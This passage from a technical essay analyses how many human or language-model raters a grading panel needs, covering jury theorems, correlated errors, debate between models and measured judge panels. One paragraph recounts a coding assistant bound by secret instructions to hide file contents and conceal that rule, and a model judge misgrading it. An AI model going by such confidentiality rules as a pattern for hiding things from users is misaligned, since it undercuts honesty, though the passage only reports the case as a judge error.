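n = ln(0.2527/c) / 0.215.

At a cost per juror of c = 0.01, a hundredth of the value of a correct conviction, the best jury has 15 members. Cutting that cost tenfold adds about 11 more. The exact number deserves little weight because the fitted curve is typically off by 0.075, which is more than the difference in value between 12 and 15 jurors.

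A more serious problem is that the jurors assume they are independent of one another. That holds in the simulation, where one juror's misleading memory doesn't make another's more likely. But in a real trial, every juror hears the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, 12 jurors may remember the same false testimony and treat their accounts as 12 separate pieces of evidence. Adding jurors would then make the jury more confident without bringing it closer to the truth.

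### Debate between language models

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether discussion improves on a simple vote. They had five copies of a model answer the same question, then read each other's answers and answer again for up to five rounds. They compared a majority vote after the debate with a majority vote on the first answers. The averages below cover seven benchmarks. In the debates shown, each copy saw all the others' answers.

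| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate used 15 answers, compared with five for voting, and gave a worse result. For Qwen, the whole difference comes from a set of arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Without that set, debate and voting score almost the same for Qwen (73.4% and 73.2%), but voting still scores about 2.5 points higher for Llama.

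Only one of the benchmarks resembles grading, in that the models had to say which of two responses people preferred. Debate did slightly better than voting on it. Llama scored 49.7% with voting and at most 54.0% after debate, while Qwen scored 48.7% with voting and at most 50.7% after debate. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these results give little reason to expect much from either method.

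Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model in which each copy's belief is like an urn of balls, one colour for each answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random, and after each round it adds one ball for every answer it sees. Suppose every urn contains six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. If each copy sees five answers, three will be right on average, so its urn will then hold an average of nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. The share of right balls is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Under this model, debate can move one copy towards the truth or away from it, but the average chance of a right answer stays the same.

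The proof assumes that each copy only counts the answers and ignores the arguments for them, so it can't show that arguments are useless. The measurements are better evidence, and they show that the average accuracy of the five copies stayed almost flat from round to round.

When raters influence each other, their majority verdict can become less accurate even if each rater's accuracy stays the same. Five independent raters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority verdict 68.3% of the time. If they talk until all five agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

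Copies also changed some right answers to wrong ones during the debates. When copies couldn't change a right answer, Qwen's average rose to more than 82%, but applying this rule requires already knowing the answers. As a practical substitute, Choi and colleagues had copies keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round result to 76.3%, still slightly below a simple vote on the first answers.

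Debate looks more useful when the raters differ in ability. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of model judges exchange rebuttals for up to three rounds on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. When the weak Qwen3-1.7B debated one of three much stronger models, accuracy rose by 28.9 to 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. The pair of Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 gained 24.3 points and reached 89.7%. Pairs from the same family and pairs of strong judges gained only 0.5 to 5.0 points.

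GLM-5.1 was right 90.0% of the time on its own, and having it debate Qwen3-4B did not improve on that. The large gains would be expected if the weak judge learned to defer to the strong one. That would be useful if the operator didn't know which judge was better, but the operator could find that out with less effort by testing both on a small set of labelled items.

Some of the gains may not come from debate. When the software couldn't read a judge's verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A, and in later rounds it kept the judge's previous verdict. A weak judge that often gave unreadable answers at first and readable ones later would therefore seem to have improved because of the discussion. Yang and colleagues didn't save the judges' full responses or log these failures. They therefore treat the results as suggestive, not as an estimate of what deliberation adds.

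### Recording votes before discussion

An operator can test whether discussion adds information by recording every rater's votes on labelled items before and after it. If it does, more votes should change from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and the final verdicts should be more accurate than a majority vote taken before the discussion. If agreement rises but accuracy doesn't, the discussion has only made the raters' votes less independent.

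Discussion can also widen the margin of a vote without improving the evidence. If five raters split three to two and the two dissenters give in during a discussion, the panel will report five to nothing. A panel that requires a large lead before giving a verdict should therefore apply that requirement to the votes cast before discussion, unless it has measured how reliable the later votes are.

Recording votes first also saves money, because the panel can discuss only the close cases. Five independent raters at p = 0.8 split three to two on 25.6% of items. At the hospital's prices, sending one of these items to the senior pharmacist costs 0.1. If discussing it costs as much as five more votes, or 0.025, discussion is better only if the panel then gets fewer than 7.5% of these paragraphs wrong. The majority answer is wrong on 20% of them before discussion, so the panel would have to correct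 most of those mistakes and introduce few new ones.

### Raters who choose their own effort

Human raters can decide how carefully to read a paragraph, and a larger panel gives each of them less reason to be careful. At p = 0.8, a rater's vote adds about seven times as much accuracy on a panel of three as on a panel of nine. A rater who cares about the verdict but dislikes the work would have to care about seven times as much to make the same effort on the larger panel. Relying on the other raters' work is called free-riding. Angere and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is limited because its jurors never free-ride.

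Gersbach and colleagues prove that when committee members choose their own effort, each does less work as the committee grows. Suppose the effort needed to reach accuracy p rises with the square of p − 0.5, and a rater working alone would choose to be right 80% of the time. By their formula, each member of a panel of three would choose an accuracy of only 64%, and the majority would be right 70% of the time. With five raters, the figures are 60% and 69%. Adding raters makes the panel less accurate here, even though they all want the right verdict and share the burden of the work.

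In *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Koriyama and Szentes (2007) argue that an oversized committee usually does little harm. In their model, each member decides whether to make the effort to gather one piece of evidence, and the committee then makes the best decision it can from the evidence gathered. Up to a certain committee size, every member gathers evidence. In larger committees, some members gather it, some may do so with a certain probability, and the rest contribute nothing.

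The best committee size is either the largest at which every member chooses to gather information or one more than that. Koriyama and Szentes prove that any larger committee does better than one two members smaller than the best size. For example, if the best size is nine, a committee of 50 does better than a committee of seven. An organisation that doesn't know the best size should therefore err on the large side.

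The proof works only if each extra piece of evidence is worth less than the one before, and the proportional drop shrinks as evidence accumulates. Koriyama and Szentes show that evidence with only two possible values, such as a pass or fail vote, breaks this condition. For example, when the two answers are equally likely and both errors are equally bad, a second vote adds nothing to the first, but a third does. The condition can hold if raters can also find no evidence either way, provided the evidence they do find is accurate enough. The result is therefore more reassuring for panels whose members can answer "cannot tell" than for those that must pass or fail every item.

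Their model also assigns no cost to members who do no work, but a hospital that pays for every vote would pay them too. At 0.005 a vote, a panel of 50 would cost 0.25 per paragraph, two and a half times the cost of sending it straight to the senior pharmacist.

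## What correlated errors and shared bias do to the arithmetic

Suppose a leaflet prints "2.5 mg" with a decimal point so faint that most readers see "25 mg". Three pharmacists check the summary without conferring, and all three approve a paragraph that gives ten times the right dose. The earlier formulas for panel size, required lead and early stopping give this shared error a low probability because they multiply the raters' separate chances of error.

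### Independence overall and independence given the item

Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent across the whole stream of items. Votes are independent given the item if, once you know the item and how hard raters find it, learning that one rater erred doesn't help you predict whether another did.

Repeated runs of one model are independent given the item but not overall. A mistake on one run suggests that the item is hard for that model, so a mistake on the next run is more likely.

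If raters don't influence each other, their votes are independent once you hold fixed the common causes, such as shared evidence and methods. But the more precisely you describe the item to make independence a safe assumption, the less safe it is to assume that every rater's accuracy exceeds one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension. Most raters are right more often than wrong over items in general, but hardly any are on leaflets with invisible decimal points.

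*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple model of this. Each item i has its own accuracy pᵢ, and every call on that item is right with probability pᵢ, independently of the other calls. This setup also fits different raters if the operator picks them at random from a large pool. pᵢ is then the share of the pool that would get the item right. The setup may not fit if one call's output feeds into the next, or if the server reuses hidden state between calls.

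The error correlation follows directly. Two votes on an item are both right with probability pᵢ², which averages to p² plus the variance of pᵢ across items. If the votes were independent overall, the figure would be p² alone. Dividing the excess by pq, the variance of a single right-or-wrong score, gives

ρ = (variance of pᵢ across items) / (pq).

The correlation is zero only if raters find every item equally hard. It is 1 if they are always right on some items and always wrong on the others.

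Accuracy varies with the item. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on checking whether long research reports and coding sessions met individual written requirements. On the research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on requirements about format but 86.4% on those about logic. Each figure is the average of its accuracy on requirements the report met and its accuracy on those it didn't. Accuracy probably varies much more between single items within each group.

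### Where a large panel ends up

A growing panel becomes almost certain to be right on items with pᵢ above one half and almost certain to be wrong on items with pᵢ below it. Its accuracy over all items therefore approaches

(share of items with pᵢ above ½) + ½ × (share with pᵢ exactly ½).

A very large panel gives the answer that most raters of its kind would give, so its accuracy is the share of items on which that answer is right. If raters are right 90% of the time on 85% of the items and 20% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 79.5%, close to the hospital's figure. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 85%, rather than the 100% expected under Condorcet's theorem.

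The limit can also be lower than the accuracy of one rater. Suppose raters are always right on 45% of items and right 45% of the time on the rest. A single rater is right on about 70% of items, but a very large panel is right on only 45%.

The Stanford entry gives a condition under which adding raters never hurts. Items that raters grade with 60% accuracy must be at least as common as items they grade with 40% accuracy, and the same must hold for 90% and 10%, or any two accuracies equally far above and below 50%. The panel's accuracy then improves with each added pair of raters, but it approaches a limit below 100% if any items mislead most raters.

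### Too many votes, even when votes are free

The 79.5% example breaks that condition, since some items have an accuracy of 20% and none have 80%. The panel's accuracy rises and then falls:

| Raters | Right on the 85% of easier items | Right on the 15% of harder items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 0.795 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 0.842 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 0.851 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 3.3% | 0.853 |
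| 9 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.852 |
| 11 | 99.97% | 1.2% | 0.851 |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 0.850 |

Seven raters are best even if votes are free. By the earlier formula for the effect of two more votes, growing a panel from n to n + 2 produces a gain on the easier items proportional to 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.09^m and a loss on the harder ones proportional to 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.16^m, where m is (n + 1)/2. The ratio of gain to loss is 7.56 × 0.5625^m, which is 4.25 for the first added pair, then 2.39, 1.34 and 0.76 for the next three. The fourth pair, which takes the panel from seven to nine, therefore does more harm than good. By then the panel makes almost no mistakes on the easier items, so more votes correct very little there, but they can still overturn correct verdicts on the harder items.

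Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derive the best size for any mixture of this kind. Let α be the share of easier items, p₁ the accuracy on them and p₂ the accuracy on the harder ones. Up to rounding, the best number of votes is

2 · ln[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ],

which is 7.0 here. The formula applies when p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and the first added pair helps. The theorem as printed reverses the condition on α and would predict a steady rise in this example, but the formula agrees with the direct calculation.

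Chen and colleagues also found the pattern in practice. When GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions, the accuracy of its majority vote rose and then fell as the number of calls grew. Accuracy kept improving on the easy questions and kept getting worse on the difficult ones. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but any model can show this pattern if it is usually wrong on enough of the items.

In the table, using too many raters lowers accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The loss is larger when raters are only slightly worse than a coin flip on many items. If each rater is right 95% of the time on 60% of items and 45% of the time on the rest, the majority vote of three raters is right on 76.6% of items, while that of a very large panel is right on only 60%. Accuracy falls slowly as raters are added, though, because when each rater is right 45% of the time, it takes many raters to make the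 majority almost always wrong.

### The effective number of votes

A common summary of correlated votes is the number of independent votes that would carry the same information. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance pq, and each pair of scores has covariance ρpq. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then dividing by n², gives the variance of the average score:

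(pq/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent votes would have variance pq/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take this formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys that sample people in clusters. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews on one street yield less information than ten spread across a city.

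As n grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.4, that limit is 2.5. Three votes are then equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, nine to 2.1, and a hundred to 2.46.

The ceiling applies when ρ stays constant as the panel grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna also consider correlations that shrink as raters are added, as they might if each new rater differed more from those already on the panel. If ρ falls in proportion to n^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, the effective number of raters keeps growing, roughly in proportion to n^β.

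The formula's result depends on whether the correlation is measured within a single item or across items. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent sampling has zero correlation by construction, so that every vote counts in full. That is true within a single item, where nine runs on one paragraph are nine independent votes on which answer the model tends to give. But across paragraphs, the runs tend to be right or wrong together, so they amount to far fewer independent votes on which answer is correct.

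### One correlation, many accuracies

The effective number describes the variance of an average, but a panel's accuracy depends on how often more than half the votes are right. Two panels of the same size can have the same accuracy per rater and the same correlation, and therefore the same effective number of votes, but reach the right verdict at different rates. This can happen, for example, with three raters at p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4.

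In a copying model, all three raters repeat a single vote on 40% of items and vote independently on the other 60%. A copied vote is right 80% of the time and a majority of three independent votes is right 89.6% of the time, so the panel's accuracy is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.896 = 0.858. Two raters are both right with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.704. This is 0.064 more than the 0.64 expected under independence, and dividing the difference by pq = 0.16 gives ρ = 0.4, as required.

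In the beta-binomial model, raters vote independently given the item, and pᵢ varies smoothly between items according to a beta distribution. Parameters of 1.2 and 0.3 give a mean of 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 and a correlation of 1/(1.5 + 1) = 0.4. All three raters are right with probability

(1.2 × 2.2 × 3.2) / (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5) = 0.644,

and exactly two are right with probability 0.181, so the panel's accuracy is 0.825.

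| Raters | Effective votes at ρ = 0.4 | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy with copying | Accuracy, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.896 | 0.858 | 0.825 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.942 | 0.885 | 0.833 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.967 | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.908 | 0.840 |
| Very many | 2.5 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.850 |

Treating effective votes as if they were independent voters can make the estimate of accuracy too high or too low. Nine copying raters count as only 2.1 effective votes but are more accurate than three independent raters, while nine beta-binomial raters are much less accurate than three independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna convert effective votes into accuracy with Condorcet's formula and report that the result can be off by about seven percentage points for teams of mixed models.

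The two models differ in how often the majority is right when the vote splits. In both, three raters split two to one on 28.8% of items, compared with 48% for independent raters. Under copying, a split can occur only when the raters voted independently, so the majority is right in 80% of splits. Under the beta-binomial model, splits come mostly from items raters find hard, and the majority is right in only 63% of them.

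At the hospital's prices, if the panel must decide every paragraph, the best size falls from nine raters to seven under copying and to three under the beta-binomial model. The total cost per paragraph rises from 0.065 to 0.135 under copying and 0.190 under the beta-binomial model, while sending every paragraph straight to the pharmacist costs 0.1. Under the beta-binomial model, the panel still costs more than the pharmacist even if it can abstain. The best fixed panel has five raters, gives a verdict only when all five agree, and costs 0.1035.

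Liu calculates the range of possible majority-vote accuracy for a given p and ρ, assuming votes are independent given the item. For three votes at p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, the range is 0.796 to 0.873. Accuracy is highest if raters are right 88% of the time on 91% of the items and always wrong on the rest. It is lowest if they are always right on 62% of the items and right 48% of the time on the rest, which makes three votes slightly less accurate than one. Liu proves that three votes are certain to be more accurate than one only if ρ is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is 0.375 here.

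For a very large panel, the same p and ρ allow any accuracy from about 0.608 to 0.992. A correlation measured on pairs of votes can therefore predict the accuracy of a panel of three fairly well, but that of a panel of a hundred hardly at all.

### Agreement under a shared bias

Abstention works by treating a large lead as evidence that the verdict is right. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on 85% of the items, but share a bias that makes them wrong 90% of the time on the other 15%. Their average accuracy is 78%. If three such raters all agree, they are either

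- right, with probability 0.85 × 0.9³ + 0.15 × 0.1³ = 0.6198, or
- wrong, with probability 0.85 × 0.1³ + 0.15 × 0.9³ = 0.1102.

So 15.1% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, although independent raters with the same average accuracy would be wrong in only 2.2% of theirs. A larger lead barely helps:

| Lead | Chance that the verdict is wrong, shared bias | Chance that the verdict is wrong, independent raters at 78% |
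|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 15.0% | 0.01% |

On the biased items, extra votes increase the wrong answer's lead at the same rate as they increase the right answer's lead on other items. A large lead therefore shows only which answer these raters tend to give, not whether the item is one of the 15% on which that answer is wrong. Early stopping has the same minimum error rate, however large a lead the rule requires.

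Under Chow's rule, a 15% chance of error is too high for a verdict at the hospital's prices, so this panel should always abstain, regardless of its size or level of agreement. Requiring unanimity from more raters would reduce coverage without improving accuracy. Three raters agree on 73% of items and nine on 39%, but about 15% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong either way.

The votes alone don't show whether raters are usually right or usually wrong, because the pattern of splits is the same at 90% accuracy as at 10%. An operator without gold labels who inferred 90% accuracy from this pattern would expect one in 730 unanimous verdicts by three raters to be wrong, when in fact about one in seven would be.

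Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent raters would. If the panel splits less often, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, its members' votes are probably correlated. They call the shortfall a "dissent deficit". Finding it requires a separate estimate of accuracy, because a panel that rarely splits may just be accurate. In this example, you can see the deficit only if you know from gold labels that average accuracy is 78%. Independent raters at that level would split on 51% of items, but this panel split on 27%.

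Peng and colleagues' paper gives an example, condensed from a real case, of an item that misled a judge. A coding assistant had secret instructions not to reveal the contents of certain files and not to mention that rule. When a user asked it to paste a key from one of the files, it refused and cited the rule as its reason. A model judge, asked whether the assistant had kept its instructions hidden, wrongly answered yes because the assistant had refused to reveal the key. Further runs of that judge might easily make the same mistake, in which case their agreement would not make the verdict more reliable.

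How much to trust agreement depends on how consistently the raters make the same mistakes. If their accuracy on the biased items were 20% instead of 10%, unanimous verdicts would be wrong 11.1% of the time with three raters, 5.8% with nine and 1.6% with 20. Unanimity would be stronger evidence of a correct verdict in a larger panel, because raters would agree less consistently on wrong answers than on right ones. But 20 raters would all agree on only about a tenth of the items.

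A unanimous verdict can also be less reliable than a near-unanimous one. In the copying model with seven raters, a single dissenter means that the raters voted independently on that item. A six-to-one verdict is therefore wrong about 0.1% of the time, whereas a seven-to-nothing verdict is wrong 15% of the time, because it often comes from a single copied vote. Sasahara and colleagues mention related work on this "paradox of unanimity". Unanimous verdicts from the actual panels in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were right 90.9% of the time, although independence would predict 99.99%.

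### When enlarging a correlated jury hurts

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, starts from the correlation between pairs of votes and doesn't ask what causes it. The jury has an odd number of members, all with the same accuracy p, and every pair of votes has the same correlation ρ. These premises don't determine the jury's accuracy, so Kaniovski adds another, that there are no higher-order correlations. Roughly, this means that the pairwise correlations account for all the dependence, with no further tendency for three or more jurors to be right or wrong together. The probability that the majority is right is then

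P(n) − ρ · n(n − 1) · (p − ½) · C(n − 2, (n−1)/2) · (pq)^((n−1)/2),

where P(n) is the value for independent votes. For competent jurors, a positive correlation lowers accuracy and a negative one raises it, because jurors who tend to err on different items correct each other more often.

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.28, the formula gives these results:

| Jurors | Probability that the majority is right |
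|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.813 |
| 7 | 0.822 |

Going from three jurors to five makes the jury slightly less accurate, but a jury of seven is more accurate than a jury of three. Kaniovski proves the general pattern that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can reduce accuracy up to a certain size, after which it improves accuracy. This is the reverse of Chen and colleagues' pattern, in which the first votes help and later ones hurt.

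The later improvement doesn't mean that a large panel will overcome a strong bias shared by all its members, because the theorem's premises rule out strong correlation in a large jury. Kaniovski shows that ρ can't exceed 2/(n − 1). At p = 0.8 the exact limit for nine jurors is 0.21, so the model can't describe nine jurors with the correlation of 0.28 used in the table. For 101 jurors, ρ can be at most 0.02.

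At ρ = 0.4, the formula gives three jurors an accuracy of 0.781, below that of one juror and below Liu's minimum of 0.796. This is possible because Kaniovski doesn't require votes to be independent given the item.

In a second theorem, Kaniovski replaces the premise about higher-order correlations. Among all joint distributions with the given p and ρ, he takes the one closest to independence, measured by the sum of squared differences in probability. Under this premise, correlation has no effect on the accuracy of a simple majority. For three jurors at p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, all three are right on 60.8% of items, exactly two on 28.8%, exactly one on none, and nobody on the remaining 10.4%. When jurors err, either one errs alone and is outvoted or all three err together, so correct votes are never outvoted. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, the same as if the jurors were independent.

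Kaniovski also calculates the range of accuracy that a given p and ρ allow when nothing else is known. For three jurors with p = 0.75 and ρ = 0.2, it runs from 0.70 to 0.90. The same calculation for p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4 gives 0.704 to 0.896. The range is wider than Liu's because it covers panels of three different models, each with its own weaknesses, as well as repeated runs of one model. For such a panel, the operator can't tell from the correlation between pairs whether three raters are better than one, and also needs to know how all three vote together.

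### A voting quota that correlation doesn't affect

Positive correlation makes votes cluster, so near-unanimous results, right or wrong, become more common. That hurts a panel that needs only a bare majority of correct votes, but it can help one that needs nearly all of them. Between these extremes, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, find a quota (the number of correct votes required) at which the probability of a correct verdict doesn't depend on the correlation. Increasing a positive correlation lowers that probability for any quota below this one and raises it for any quota above.

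The premises are again equal accuracy and equal correlation for every pair. Kaniovski (2010), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications*, gives the formula for the case without higher-order correlations. The probability of at least k correct votes out of n is its value under independence plus

½ρ(n − 1) · ((k − 1)/(n − 1) − p) · D,

where D is the rate at which the probability under independence rises with p. Since D is positive, the effect of correlation depends on the middle bracket, which is zero when

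k = 1 + (n − 1)p.

At p = 0.8, this means five votes out of six or nine out of eleven. For other panel sizes the result may not be a whole number, and the nearest quota removes most but not all of the effect.

With this protection, the panel reaches a correct verdict on fewer items. Eleven raters at p = 0.8 produce at least nine correct votes on only 61.7% of items, while a single rater is right on 80%. A simple majority of the eleven is right on 98.8% of items if the raters are independent, and on 90.1% at ρ = 0.2, the strongest correlation the model allows. As panels grow, the quota moves towards the average number of correct votes, so the chance of reaching it falls towards one half.

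The quota also holds only the rate of correct verdicts constant as correlation changes. If either answer needs nine votes, wrong verdicts are rare but rise from 19 per million items under independence to 506 per million at ρ = 0.2. The panel gives no verdict on the other 38% of items, and whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of abstaining. At the hospital's prices and ρ = 0.2, the nine-vote quota costs 0.094 per paragraph, compared with 0.154 for a simple majority of the same eleven raters.

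That saving holds only if there are no higher-order correlations, and a shared bias creates them. If the eleven raters were each right 90% of the time on 85% of items and wrong 90% of the time on the rest, 15% of the verdicts that reached the nine-vote quota would still be wrong.

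## How much independent evidence real panels hold

How many raters to use depends heavily on how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured the error correlation in several real panels, mostly of language models. The correlation ranges from about 0.3 between different models to more than 0.9 between runs of the same model.

### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, provides the most detailed measurement. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 4 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Each item has labels from 100 human annotators, and their most common answer is the gold label. Kohli drew 1,000 items from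 each of three datasets of this general kind.

On MNLI, the main dataset, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for effective votes, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Its majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items.

Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses one label with another, then simulated panels whose judges made their errors independently. These panels were right about 94% of the time. The binomial formula gives only 87% for nine raters at 67.5% accuracy, because it doesn't account for wrong votes splitting between two labels. The real panel also did worse than three independent judges of average accuracy, who would be right at least 75% of the time.

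All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had erred independently at the average rate, we would expect all nine to be right on about 29 items and wrong on less than one. The judges also shared a bias toward the label "contradiction". It accounts for about half of their errors on the 51 items they all missed, although it is the right answer on only 16.5% of items.

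The earlier figure of 90.9% accuracy for unanimous verdicts comes from 319 of these items. On the rest, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. When abstaining costs 0.1, a unanimous verdict's 9.1% chance of error is just low enough for the hospital to accept the verdict. But a panel with this record would abstain on 68% of items, for a total cost of 0.142 per item, compared with 0.1 for sending everything to the pharmacist.

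Using models from different companies helped only slightly, because errors were almost as correlated between model families (0.39) as within them (about 0.44). Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference.

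Averaged over all possible subsets, two judges give 1.45 effective votes, three give 1.69, five give 1.96 and nine give 2.18. Kohli therefore says that five judges provide 90% of the independence of nine. This levelling off follows almost automatically from the formula and the average correlation, so it isn't separate evidence that a sixth judge is useless. Removing one judge at a time gives more direct evidence, and it raised the panel's accuracy in six of the nine cases, by up to 1.3 percentage points.

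### How far to trust the nine-judge result

Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong. A third of Kohli's sample consists of items on which annotators disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 items that every judge missed come from that third. On average, 35% of annotators had given the panel's answer on those 51 items. An ordinary set of items would probably contain fewer such disputes.

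Disputed items don't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, which uses fixed gold labels instead of annotator majorities, they had 1.99. The panel was right 92.7% of the time on RewardBench, compared with a predicted 99.5% for independent judges.

The simulation allowed for difficulty by sorting items into three levels of human disagreement. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, and using ten levels explained 13.5%. Since the judges voted separately and could not influence each other, the rest of the gap means that human disagreement is a poor guide to which items are hard for language models.

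Kohli also compares the panel with its best member, which was about as accurate on MNLI (71.8%) and more accurate on the other datasets. But finding the best member requires gold labels, and it differed even between similar datasets. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Choosing the best of nine models on the same items used to measure its accuracy also slightly overstates that accuracy, though luck can hardly explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's 6.5-point lead over the panel on SNLI.

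An operator with no labels would have to pick a judge at random, and the panel beats the average judge on MNLI by 4.5 points. At the hospital's prices, that gain is worth 0.045 per item and the eight extra votes cost 0.04, so the gain would barely exceed the cost.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Kohli estimates that ten human labels hold between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models, and suggests that the shortage of independence is specific to language models. But the gold label is the annotators' most common answer, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct. This makes human errors look less correlated than they may be. The ten labels were also drawn at random from the pooled answers of all 100 annotators, so they don't show how ten particular people would err across many items.

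### Repeated runs of one model

Panels made of repeated runs hold even less independent evidence. Yang and colleagues also built juries by asking one model the same question several times at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges, the correlation between runs' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At those correlations, five runs are worth about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax.

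For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The increase from one vote to five is about eight of the 419 comparisons, so it could easily be chance. A real gain would be surprising when accuracy is below one half.

If the hospital's raters were repeated runs of one model with p = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7, the beta-binomial model predicts that going from one run to three would add 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. That is half the gain needed to justify the two extra votes. At a correlation of 0.95, the gain would be about a hundredth of a point. At 0.4, a typical correlation between different models, it would be 2.5 points.

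Yang and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model against their juries' actual accuracy. The formula for independent votes was off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons. The beta-binomial model was off by a median of 0.8 and 0.4 points, and never by more than two. This is a weaker test than the MiniMax juries provide, because Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes they were trying to explain, and at a correlation of 0.95 any reasonable model would predict that extra votes hardly matter.

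Kohli's panel provides another test because it consists of nine different models, and the paper reports how often they were all right or all wrong. The table compares those counts with calculations from the two models of correlation described earlier. The calculations use an accuracy of 67.5%, a correlation of 0.391 and, for simplicity, only two possible answers.

| | All nine right, per 1,000 items | All nine wrong, per 1,000 items | Majority right |
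|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on MNLI | 290 | 51 | 72.0% |
| Beta-binomial model | 288 | 47 | 70.9% |
| Copying model | 282 | 127 | 79.2% |
| Independent judges | 29 | 0.04 | 86.8% |

The beta-binomial model fits well, while the copying model predicts far too many items that every rater gets wrong. At the hospital's prices and a correlation of 0.4, the best size was seven raters under the copying model and three under the beta-binomial model. This evidence favours the smaller panel, but it comes from one dataset.

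### Confident consensus about web pages

Predicting which of two web pages will sell more is a useful test of consensus because customers' behavior determines the right answer. In an A/B test, a company shows each version of a page to a random share of visitors and counts how many buy or sign up. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the winners of 330 such tests from screenshots, with 16 to 20 votes on each. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions and so has an interest in the results, but the company set its main tests and decision rules in advance and published many failures.

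The new version of the page won about three quarters of the tests, so a judge that always picked it would look accurate. Dooskin therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel's majority scored 0.14. The labels were also unreliable, since 44% of the recorded winners came from tests with no statistically significant difference between the pages. On the significant tests alone, kappa was 0.11, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

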